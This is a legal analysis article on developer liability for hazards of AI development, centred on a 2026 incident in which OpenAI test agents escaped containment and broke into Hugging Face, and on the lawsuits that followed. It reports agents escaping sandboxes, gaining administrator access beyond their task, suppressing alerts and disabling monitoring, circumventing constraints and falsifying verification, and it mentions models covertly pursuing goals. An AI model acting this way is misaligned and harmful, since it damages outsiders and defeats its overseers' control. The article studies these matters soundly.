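# Legal liability for hazards created during the development of advanced AI

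## What counts as a development hazard, and what a liability category decides

Liability for the hazards of AI development concerns the harm, or risk of harm, that a developer creates for outsiders while building an AI model, before or apart from any sale. The developer is the company or body that trains the model and controls its testing, storage and release. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers) can break into another company's servers while its developer is still testing it. A thief can copy a finished model. A research system that no customer ever uses can damage networks that other people depend on. The injured person in such cases has usually not bought anything from the developer or signed a contract with it, so neither contract law nor consumer law offers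 an obvious claim.

Liability for these hazards is mostly a matter of tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Many legal scholars would replace or supplement it with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, product liability, or a rule that treats the AI system somewhat like an employee, and the choice affects who wins a lawsuit.

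The liability category also affects what counts as a hazard. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use "AI model hazards" to mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, because they want investigators to look at management's decisions before the model's behaviour. This usage fits negligence well but is too narrow for strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages for a danger that remained even though every safeguard was reasonable.

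### Where the risk arises

A model's weights start as more or less random numbers, which a learning algorithm adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs match its training examples. At that point the model only predicts text and can hardly harm a stranger. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model acts in an environment, receives a score and changes so as to score higher next time. If the environment has a working route to the internet, this trial and error can affect other people's computers. The scoring can also teach unwanted behavior. Companies told METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that they had seen models circumvent constraints and falsify verification. METR attributed this to training incentives in a May 2026 report that Ramakrishnan cites.

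Testing creates its own hazard because evaluators deliberately try to draw out a model's most harmful abilities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

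Outsiders see least of internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Stix and colleagues expect companies to run their most capable systems internally first, and never to release some of them, for competitive reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers helps a leading company extend its lead, and the company may prefer to keep that advantage to itself. An internal version may lack the safeguards of its public counterpart and have wider permissions, and the company may use it to help build its successor.

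Stix and colleagues worry most about two scenarios. In one, a model covertly pursues its own goals while automating research, gathering access and resources unnoticed. In the other, a company's internal AI capabilities rise rapidly, giving it power that democratic institutions can neither see nor check. They conceded in 2025 that no public evidence showed whether or not companies handled their internal systems carefully. A court could face a claim even if it believed in neither scenario. In a more ordinary example from Ramakrishnan, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, the model endorses a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

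Storage matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, with modest technical skill, remove its safeguards. The likely thieves include employees and hostile states. Developers also sometimes move weights off-site, as when OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed security, carried a model's weights into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A developer that gives a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there runs much the same risk as one that stores its weights insecurely.

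Release is the last stage of development covered here. A developer that keeps the weights and offers access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off users, but if it posts the weights for download, it can do neither and cannot take them back. Some developers give a powerful model first to selected parties, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Any injury comes after release, but decisions about how much to test, which safeguards to use and what kind of access to offer are part of development.

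### What a claimant has to prove

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the elements of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and an injury that the law recognises.

There is seldom any doubt that a company owes a duty of care when its own conduct causes physical harm. Everyone owes reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues stress that this duty does not derive from any contract. Whether a developer owes a duty is uncertain when someone else uses its model to cause harm. Some courts have shielded gun makers from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable, and a court could treat AI developers the same way.

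Breach means that the developer took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. The developer holds almost all the evidence of this. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) find in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not transparent enough about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance. An outsider will therefore often have to sue before learning what went wrong.

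Causation has two parts. First, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, which requires more than showing that the model caused the injury. If a developer skipped a round of safety tests, the claimant must persuade the court that those tests would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have found the flaw and kept the model offline. The second part, proximate cause, limits the consequences for which a defendant is liable. It typically excludes injuries that the defendant could not reasonably have anticipated.

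The last element, damage, may be the most awkward to apply to the hazards of AI development. Claimants can usually recover for personal injury and property damage, but courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. An intruding agent may break nothing and still leave its victim with weeks of investigation and a good deal of lost business. Ramakrishnan calls the resulting gap a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts close it by widening the duty of care where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Courts have not yet adopted that rule.

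### From intent to strict liability

Lawyers rank liability by the defendant's state of mind. A person acts with intent if they want a result or know that it is substantially certain to follow. The next level down is recklessness, where a person knows of a serious risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and disregards it even though the burden of avoiding it would be small relative to the risk. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, even if they are unaware of the risk. Under strict liability, a person can be liable even if they took reasonable care.

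The same harm can fall into any of these categories, depending on what the developer's staff intended, knew and did. For example, an agent under test might escape and wipe a stranger's database. If an engineer directed it to wipe that database, the harm is intentional. If she saw the agent probing outside machines and let the run continue when she could have cut the connection in a minute, she was probably reckless. If nobody on the team had checked whether the test environment had a route to the internet, a jury could well find negligence. If the team had checked everything a competent team would and still lost control of the agent, only strict liability would make the developer pay.

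Liability categories that require less fault are easier for a claimant to prove, but those that require more fault open up more remedies. Compensatory damages cover the claimant's loss. Courts can award punitive damages beyond that loss to punish or deter egregious conduct, and are more likely to do so when the wrongdoing was intentional. The comparison below outlines the main categories in US tort law, though details differ from state to state.

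| Category | What the claimant must prove | Who can be sued | Recoverable losses | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional tort | An intentional act of the kind that the particular tort forbids; usually resulting harm | The wrongdoer; also the employer, if an employee acted within the scope of the job | Depends on the tort, and can include economic or emotional loss; punitive damages more likely | Consent, self-defence, necessity |
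| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation, damage | Anyone whose lack of care caused the harm; also that person's employer | Injury and property damage; economic or emotional loss alone only in narrow circumstances | No duty; unforeseeable harm; the claimant's own carelessness |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | That the activity qualifies, and that its characteristic danger caused the harm | Whoever carries on the activity; usually not the maker of a dangerous object after its sale | Mainly injury and property damage | Voluntary acceptance of the risk; reasonable care is no defence |
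| Product liability | Commercial sale or distribution, a defect at that time, injury, causation | The manufacturer and other commercial sellers in the chain | Injury and damage to other property | No product or no sale; no defect; unforeseeable misuse or alteration |

Product liability is only partly strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Vicarious liability is mixed in a different way, because an employer can be liable without being at fault, but only if a member of its staff has committed a tort. Under a 2025 California statute, a defendant in any of the liability categories cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

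### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

Tort is a branch of civil liability. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and must show that its case is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including a guilty state of mind for most serious offences. Regulatory liability comes from breaking a rule set by a legislature or agency, and an agency can often act before anyone is injured. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could extend beyond public release. On that reading, some of these rules may already cover a model that never leaves the company.

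Several proceedings can run at once over the same event. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a number of state attorneys general. Civil suits can also come from parties other than the victim and seek remedies other than damages. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and asked for an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. A negligence claim by the same group would have needed an injury of a kind that negligence law recognises.

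The answers also depend on the legal system. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges made most of tort law case by case, and each of the 50 US states has its own version. Courts can therefore adapt old doctrines, but the rule stays uncertain until a suitable case is decided, and most claims settle first. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that began in October 2024, aims to derive principles for AI harm from existing common-law doctrine. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, courts start from a code. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and does not list protected interests. The German code protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so a claimant who has lost only money generally needs a narrower ground, such as the breach of a protective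 statute. If an escaped AI agent caused a company great expense without damaging anything, the company might therefore have a better claim in France than in Germany.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases separate the difficulties that real incidents tend to mix.

In a test escape, a developer runs a hacking test on an AI agent in an environment the developer believes is closed. The agent finds a way out, obtains login details, enters an outsider's servers and copies files. Nobody told it to attack the outsider. Causation is simplest in this case because no other wrongdoer comes between the developer and the victim. The uncertainty is about fault, because no human intended the intrusion, and about damage, because the victim's losses may be largely economic.

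**The stolen model.** A developer keeps a dangerous model private, but a thief copies the weights and passes them on. Other people use them to attack a hospital's computer systems, and patients die. The law compensates death and physical injury more readily than other harms, but the developer's conduct led to these deaths only through the crimes of the thief and the attackers. The victims' families may never identify or be able to sue either group. A claim against the developer would rest on how securely it stored the weights.

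**The modified model.** The developer deliberately posted the model's weights for download with safeguards built in, a stranger removed the safeguards by further training, and someone then used the altered version to commit a crime. Liability is likely to depend heavily on how far the developer could have foreseen the alteration. Ramakrishnan describes a milder variant, in which a university carelessly adapts a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. The removal of safeguards from a freely available model is easier to foresee, because developers know that people can do it.

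**The mass outage.** An internal research agent with broad permissions corrupts software that thousands of other organisations rely on. Hospitals, banks and shops lose their systems for days, and the total loss exceeds the developer's total assets. Even a claimant with perfect evidence may recover only a fraction of their loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. If a court imposes full liability, the developer is *judgment-proof* for the part it cannot pay, so the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss.

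## Intent, knowledge and computer crime: the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test of how well two of the company's models could hack. City & State PA (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, and no one at OpenAI is known to have told them to attack anyone outside it. Most hacking offences depend on what a person intended or knew, so a court would need to establish both what the agents did and when OpenAI's staff learned that they had left the isolated environment.

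### The incidents of 2026

The fullest public chronology comes from a complaint against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit legal group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), much of the complaint's account rests on a technical report by OpenAI itself and an independent one by METR. The table combines the complaint's dates with those of the attack on RubyGems, a library of shared code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*); OpenAI's announcement (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*); and the breach of an Australian Medicare portal (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

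| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents attack RubyGems |
| By 26 May | Agents in the hacking tests reach the internet |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal |
| 26 June | Agents in the tests take administrator control of an internal OpenAI software tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes its compromised copy of that tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
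| 10–11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| September | The Australian government learns of the Medicare breach |

The LASST complaint says that about 700 agents took part in the July attack, looking for data that would help them score better on the test. In under 13 hours they gained administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters. They also obtained confidential information, including login credentials for its live systems. These accounts describe a loss of secrecy and control more than damage to property. In the Australian case, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

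What OpenAI knew is in dispute. The state of California has also sued, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's position that it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the preceding weeks. LASST goes further, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The difference matters legally because a company that missed a warning may only have been careless, but one that read it and carried on could be reckless or worse.

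According to the state's complaint, OpenAI later admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models have carried out hacks. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

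### Purpose, knowledge, wilful blindness and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute wrote and many US states have drawn on, ranks guilty states of mind. The highest is purpose, which means that the person is trying to bring about the result. If an agent escaped a test and broke into an outsider's servers, someone at the developer would have to have wanted it to get into those servers. An engineer who tells an agent to break into a practice target does not have that purpose when the agent attacks a stranger's machine without instruction.

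A person acts knowingly if they are aware of the relevant facts or practically certain of the result. Suppose the engineer starts the test on Monday, believing that the environment is closed, and on Wednesday an alert shows the agent copying files from an outside company. She does not know of any unauthorised access on Monday, but if she reads the alert and leaves the agent running, a prosecutor could argue that she knowingly caused any access that follows. Her inaction could count against her because she started the process and is able to stop it.

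Courts also treat some people as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that the fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An engineer who strongly suspected that the agent was loose, and switched off the network log so that nobody could find out, would probably meet both requirements. The doctrine does little about monitoring that is merely poor. It would not cover a team that collected the logs but never got round to reading them, or a company that never thought to keep any.

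Recklessness is easier to prove. Under the Model Penal Code it means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. This is somewhat stricter than the tort standard, which can be met by knowing facts that make the risk obvious. A developer that discovers one escape, repairs part of the fault and restarts the same test may well be reckless about the next escape. For OpenAI, much would depend on what its staff understood when they resumed testing on 7 July. If they knew that agents had taken over an internal tool and reached the internet, they knew that the containment had failed. The charge is much weaker if they had not yet worked that out, or reasonably thought they had fixed the containment.

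Courts judge a company's knowledge and intent by those of its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. That approach would help a prosecutor if one team had known about the compromised tool and another had known which safeguards were switched off. Other courts have been reluctant to attribute a guilty mind to a company when no single employee had one.

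The developer's state of mind is less useful for establishing its liability in the other three test cases. The thief who steals a model and the people who then use it against a hospital act with purpose, but the developer wanted to keep the model private. A developer that posts weights for download knows that some strangers will remove the safeguards, which is far less than knowing about a particular crime. In the mass outage, the research agent had broad permissions, so it may not even have accessed anything without authorisation.

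### Why the federal hacking statute may not apply

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and obtain information from it. Two of the Act's offences of causing damage also require intentional access without authorisation, although one requires only recklessness about the damage and the other requires no fault about it.

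In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released an experimental program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the country. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant to enter computers without permission, and the statute at the time required intent only for the entry. A developer whose agent escapes from a test has a defence that Morris lacked, because the developer did not mean to enter any outsider's computer.

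Johnson also cites the Justice Department's manual, which says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the statute as now written for a charge. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

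Hugging Face could in principle bring a civil suit under the same Act. A victim usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. This would avoid negligence law's difficulty with purely economic loss, but Hugging Face would still need to prove intentional access. The Act also excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a suit that was essentially about OpenAI building a poorly contained test environment might also fail under that exclusion.

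Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued at a Senate hearing that the problem lies in how people describe the events. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment" that contained the defendant's own confession. The LASST complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed awareness that their conduct was unethical and outside the scope of the task, and that agents did not try to notify any human. If an employee had written down similar reasoning, it would hurt their defense at trial.

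But the substitution assumes what a prosecutor would have to prove. US courts convict companies of crimes that their employees commit within the scope of their work, and in those cases the company's guilt derives from a person with a guilty mind. With an AI agent, the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that text produced during a model's reasoning is knowledge in the legal sense, and that this knowledge belongs to the company. Ohm's comparison is a good argument that the law should cover such conduct, but a weaker argument that the present statute does.

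Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, bases his argument on what the company knew, so it does not require a machine to know anything. He told Johnson that the company behind the first such incident could say it had not known its agents were capable of this. In his view, no company can say that after a second, third or fourth incident, and a further break-in is at least knowing. California's figure of 80 losses of control gives his argument some support. July may also not have been the first time, since LASST's chronology has agents reaching the internet by 26 May.

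The weakness is that knowing about a risk differs from knowing that a particular event will happen. Suppose that each test run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an escape. A developer that does 5,000 runs can be more than 99% sure of at least one escape, yet before any particular run it will rightly expect none. The same problem arises in tort law with large construction projects, whose managers can be almost certain that someone will be hurt. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's statement of US tort law, suggests treating such certainty as intent only when the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group. An escaped AI could harm anyone with a computer on the internet, and that group is too large to meet this test.

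Repetition is therefore better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. Recklessness could still be expensive in a civil case, because a jury may award punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, but it is not enough for the federal access offence. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if a developer had kept running the same test unchanged while its agents repeatedly attacked the same outside service, or if staff knew that their warning systems were unreliable. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that has learned this can less easily rely on the absence of an alert as proof that nothing was wrong.

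English law leaves a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Australia's federal Criminal Code sets a similar test, but gives prosecutors more ways to prove a company's intention, such as showing that its corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach. California makes a similar accusation against OpenAI, blaming the attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. Even in Australia, the prosecution would normally need to prove a forbidden act by an employee, agent or officer of the company, and it is unclear whether an AI agent is an "agent" in that sense.

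### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Constantin cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

The complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of the California Penal Code, also called the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Section 502 covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for certain harmful code. The provision on causing access fits a case where agents escape a test better than the federal wording does, because the developer started the agents.

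LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and tries to do so in two ways. First, it alleges that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and it relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which rules out the defence that the agents acted alone. Second, it alleges, as Lotz reports, that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In support, it points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and to set them tasks that they could not solve as intended. Those decisions may well show that staff knew they were running a dangerous test, but not that anybody knew, or avoided finding out, that agents were inside Hugging Face.

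Section 502 allows the owner of the computers to sue, but Hugging Face has not done so. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED that his group acted because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons. LASST is instead suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The ban on unlawful practices allows a plaintiff to base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, and LASST alleges a violation of section 502.

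LASST also says that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, because the company makes unsafe decisions and leaves outsiders to bear the consequences. Here it alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The unfairness claim may be harder to defeat than the other, since a practice can be unfair even if nobody knew of a particular intrusion. But California courts have used several tests of unfairness, and it is hard to predict which one a judge would apply to a safety test.

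An obvious defence for OpenAI is to challenge LASST's standing, meaning its right to bring the case. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, and LASST was not hacked. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident, and that it has given three such briefings. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), holding that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided that the spending is separate from the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that the briefings were part of preparing the lawsuit, or that briefing people about AI incidents is part of LASST's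 normal work.

LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not give it. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, whether directly or through AI agents that it develops or uses. It would also forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. If OpenAI broke such an order, the court could punish it for contempt. But under an order against *knowing* access, OpenAI could still defend the next escape by arguing that no one at the company knew about it. The broader order against unfair practices would have more effect on how OpenAI runs its tests, but it is vaguer and so harder to enforce.

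OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling. Defendants in OpenAI's position often begin with a demurrer, an objection that the alleged facts, even if true, would not support a claim.

California's suit, filed in the same court on 16 November, avoids some of these problems. The Attorney General can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered any loss and, unlike LASST, can ask for civil penalties. The state also argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. According to Boone, the state wants the court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them.

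The state also uses the idea of knowledge differently. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and says that this made the attack foreseeable. On the state's account, OpenAI knew the condition of its own safeguards, and company documents could prove that even if the break-in surprised every member of staff. Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports that the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. If other labs have the same problem, that may help OpenAI to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though it also makes it harder for any lab to say that an escape was unimaginable.

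### Proposals to extend criminal liability

On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, several US senators from both parties called for new civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that the threat of liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

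The main objection to such a law is that it could criminalise accidents. That risk depends on the state of mind the law requires. If a developer were guilty whenever its agent entered a computer without authorisation, even a team that had taken every known precaution would be guilty. If the law required recklessness, it would cover a developer that restarted a test after a known escape, but not one that had no warning. An offence that mentioned AI agents by name but kept the present requirement of knowledge might change very little.

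US law does sometimes punish accidents. Under the Clean Water Act, negligently discharging a pollutant can be a crime. Edward Hanousek, who supervised a railway construction project in Alaska, was off duty when a contractor's backhoe struck a pipeline and spilled oil into the Skagway River. A jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1999. The court reasoned that people who work with dangerous materials should expect strict regulation. Supporters of an AI offence could make the same argument about a company that removes a model's safeguards and then tests how well it hacks.

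One practical reason for caution is that an offence that treated users like developers would threaten people with little power to prevent the harm. A small business that uses an AI agent for bookkeeping, for example, cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Another is that criminal liability could reduce what the public learns. Much of LASST's evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI chose to publish. If its staff might go to prison over such a report, a company would have good reason to disclose less or keep fewer logs. A duty to keep records and report incidents, with its own penalties, would partly offset that incentive.

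## Whether an AI agent's act counts as the developer's act

If an AI agent breaks into a computer, the victim cannot sue the agent. They could sue an employee who did the same as part of their job, and often the employer too. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that US law treats an AI system as property, with no duties of its own, so a claim over its conduct has to name a person or company, just as a dog-bite victim sues the owner.

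A court could connect the agent's conduct to a defendant in three ways. It could treat the agent as a tool, so that whoever used it performed the act. It could treat the agent like an employee and hold the company vicariously liable, even if no human employee did anything wrong. Or it could ask only whether the developer itself was careless in building, testing or running the agent.

Treating the agent as a tool works well when a person chose the harm. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with competitors. Software had set the prices, but he had programmed it to carry out the agreement. Likewise, if people steal a model and direct it at a hospital, the attack is theirs. The approach does little for the victim when an agent escapes from a test, because no one at the developer picked the target. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) reserves the label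 "pure tool" for systems that a person controls step by step, and developers build agents so that no one has to do that.

### The argument for vicarious liability

Employers are liable for torts that their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Some AI agents now do work that employees used to do, so employers should be liable for the agents' torts as well.

The rule that employers are liable for what their employees do on the job is settled law. It is usually justified because the employer directs the work, profits from it, and can train and supervise the workers. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, argues that these reasons apply equally to software that a company substantially controls and benefits from. He warns that companies otherwise have a reason to automate, since replacing a worker with an algorithm can remove a source of liability. Diamantis (2020) also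 argues that requiring both control and benefit keeps the rule fair, because a company would not be liable for harm from an algorithm that it gains nothing from or cannot fix.

The internal research agent in the mass-outage case easily meets both conditions. It does a researcher's job on the developer's machines, with permissions the developer granted. An agent under test is a harder case because it is the subject of the experiment and does not obviously work for anyone. But the developer benefits from the results and controls the agent until containment fails. A court would have to decide whether control before the escape is enough. If the developer had to be in control at the moment of harm, the worst containment failures would be the hardest to attribute to the developer.

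A developer is not vicariously liable for what its model does after someone else has stolen or modified it. Ramakrishnan compares a downloaded model to a young person who gets job training from a charity and later commits a tort while working for someone else. The charity may have trained him badly, but he was not acting on its behalf.

### Whether an agent can commit a tort

Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so on a literal reading it cannot commit a tort.

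An AI agent cannot be sued, but this is a lesser obstacle. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer for an injury he had carelessly caused at work, even though the law then barred her from suing him. The husband had still done something wrongful, however, so to extend the rule to AI, a court would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* offers one way to justify this step, which is to treat autonomous machines as a new category of legal agents without personhood and hold the people or companies that deploy them liable.

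Intentional torts are the easier kind to apply to AI agents. Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability as the main rule, but he thinks an AI agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. He sees little difficulty in calling it the equivalent of an intentional tort if an agent hired a hitman.

Treating the agent as an employee would give the victim only the claims it would have against a human intruder, and those can be weak. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a former employee who sent mass emails to Intel's staff had not committed trespass to its computers, because the messages neither damaged nor impaired them. A developer whose agent copies files but leaves the servers running might escape liability for the same reason. The victim would then need a claim under a hacking statute,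 and such statutes raise difficulties about knowledge and intent.

French law could make a developer liable without a court deciding whether the agent's act counts as the developer's. Under article 1242 of the Civil Code, people are liable for damage done by things in their keeping, and the claimant does not have to show that the thing was defective or its keeper at fault. It is unsettled how far this covers software. The rule also has a limit that would matter if a model were stolen. In the *Franck* case of 1941, a thief killed a postman with a stolen car, and France's highest civil court held that the owner was no longer the car's keeper because he had lost the use, direction and control of it.

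### Whether a break-in is within the scope of the task

Even if a court accepts that an agent can commit something like a tort, the developer may reply that the break-in was not part of the agent's job. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. His example is an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation along the way. He thinks that calling the fraud part of the agent's job would stretch the doctrine badly.

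An AI agent's act may count as the developer's even if the developer had forbidden it. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable when its driver obstructed a rival's bus against company instructions, because he was trying to win business for his employer. By contrast, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an internal auditor who leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge against the company.

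The Hugging Face agents look more like the bus driver because, according to LASST, they were trying to do better on OpenAI's test. Yao proposes that courts settle such questions by checking the agent's logs for a chain of subgoals and tool calls that connects the assigned objective to the harmful step. If there is none, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for a substantial departure from the job, for which the employer is not liable.

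This means the claim against the developer would be weakest when the agent's training has gone most wrong. An agent that cheats on its assigned task stays within the scope of its work, but one that has acquired its own goals and secretly pursues them resembles the auditor with a grudge. Yao avoids this problem by making the developer liable for a defective design when an agent goes off on a frolic, but that depends on product liability, which usually requires a sale.

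Some US courts define the scope of employment more broadly. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on a drydock and flooded it. He was not trying to serve his employer, the US government, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage of this general sort was a foreseeable risk of keeping a crew there. A court that took the same approach to AI could treat escapes as a characteristic risk of testing agents that hack, whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

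### What a "reasonable AI" would be

If the agent's conduct resembles carelessness more than intentional wrongdoing, the court needs a standard to judge it by, and it is unclear what should replace the reasonable person standard.

In *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) argues that suppliers of AI already face strict liability, and that this discourages the use of systems that would cause fewer accidents than humans do. Once a supplier has shown that its system is safer than a person on average, he would make the supplier liable only if the system did something that would be negligent in a person. For a hazard that arises before any sale, judging the AI's own act by this standard would have the unintended effect of increasing the developer's liability, because the strict product rules that Abbott wants to soften mostly do not apply there.

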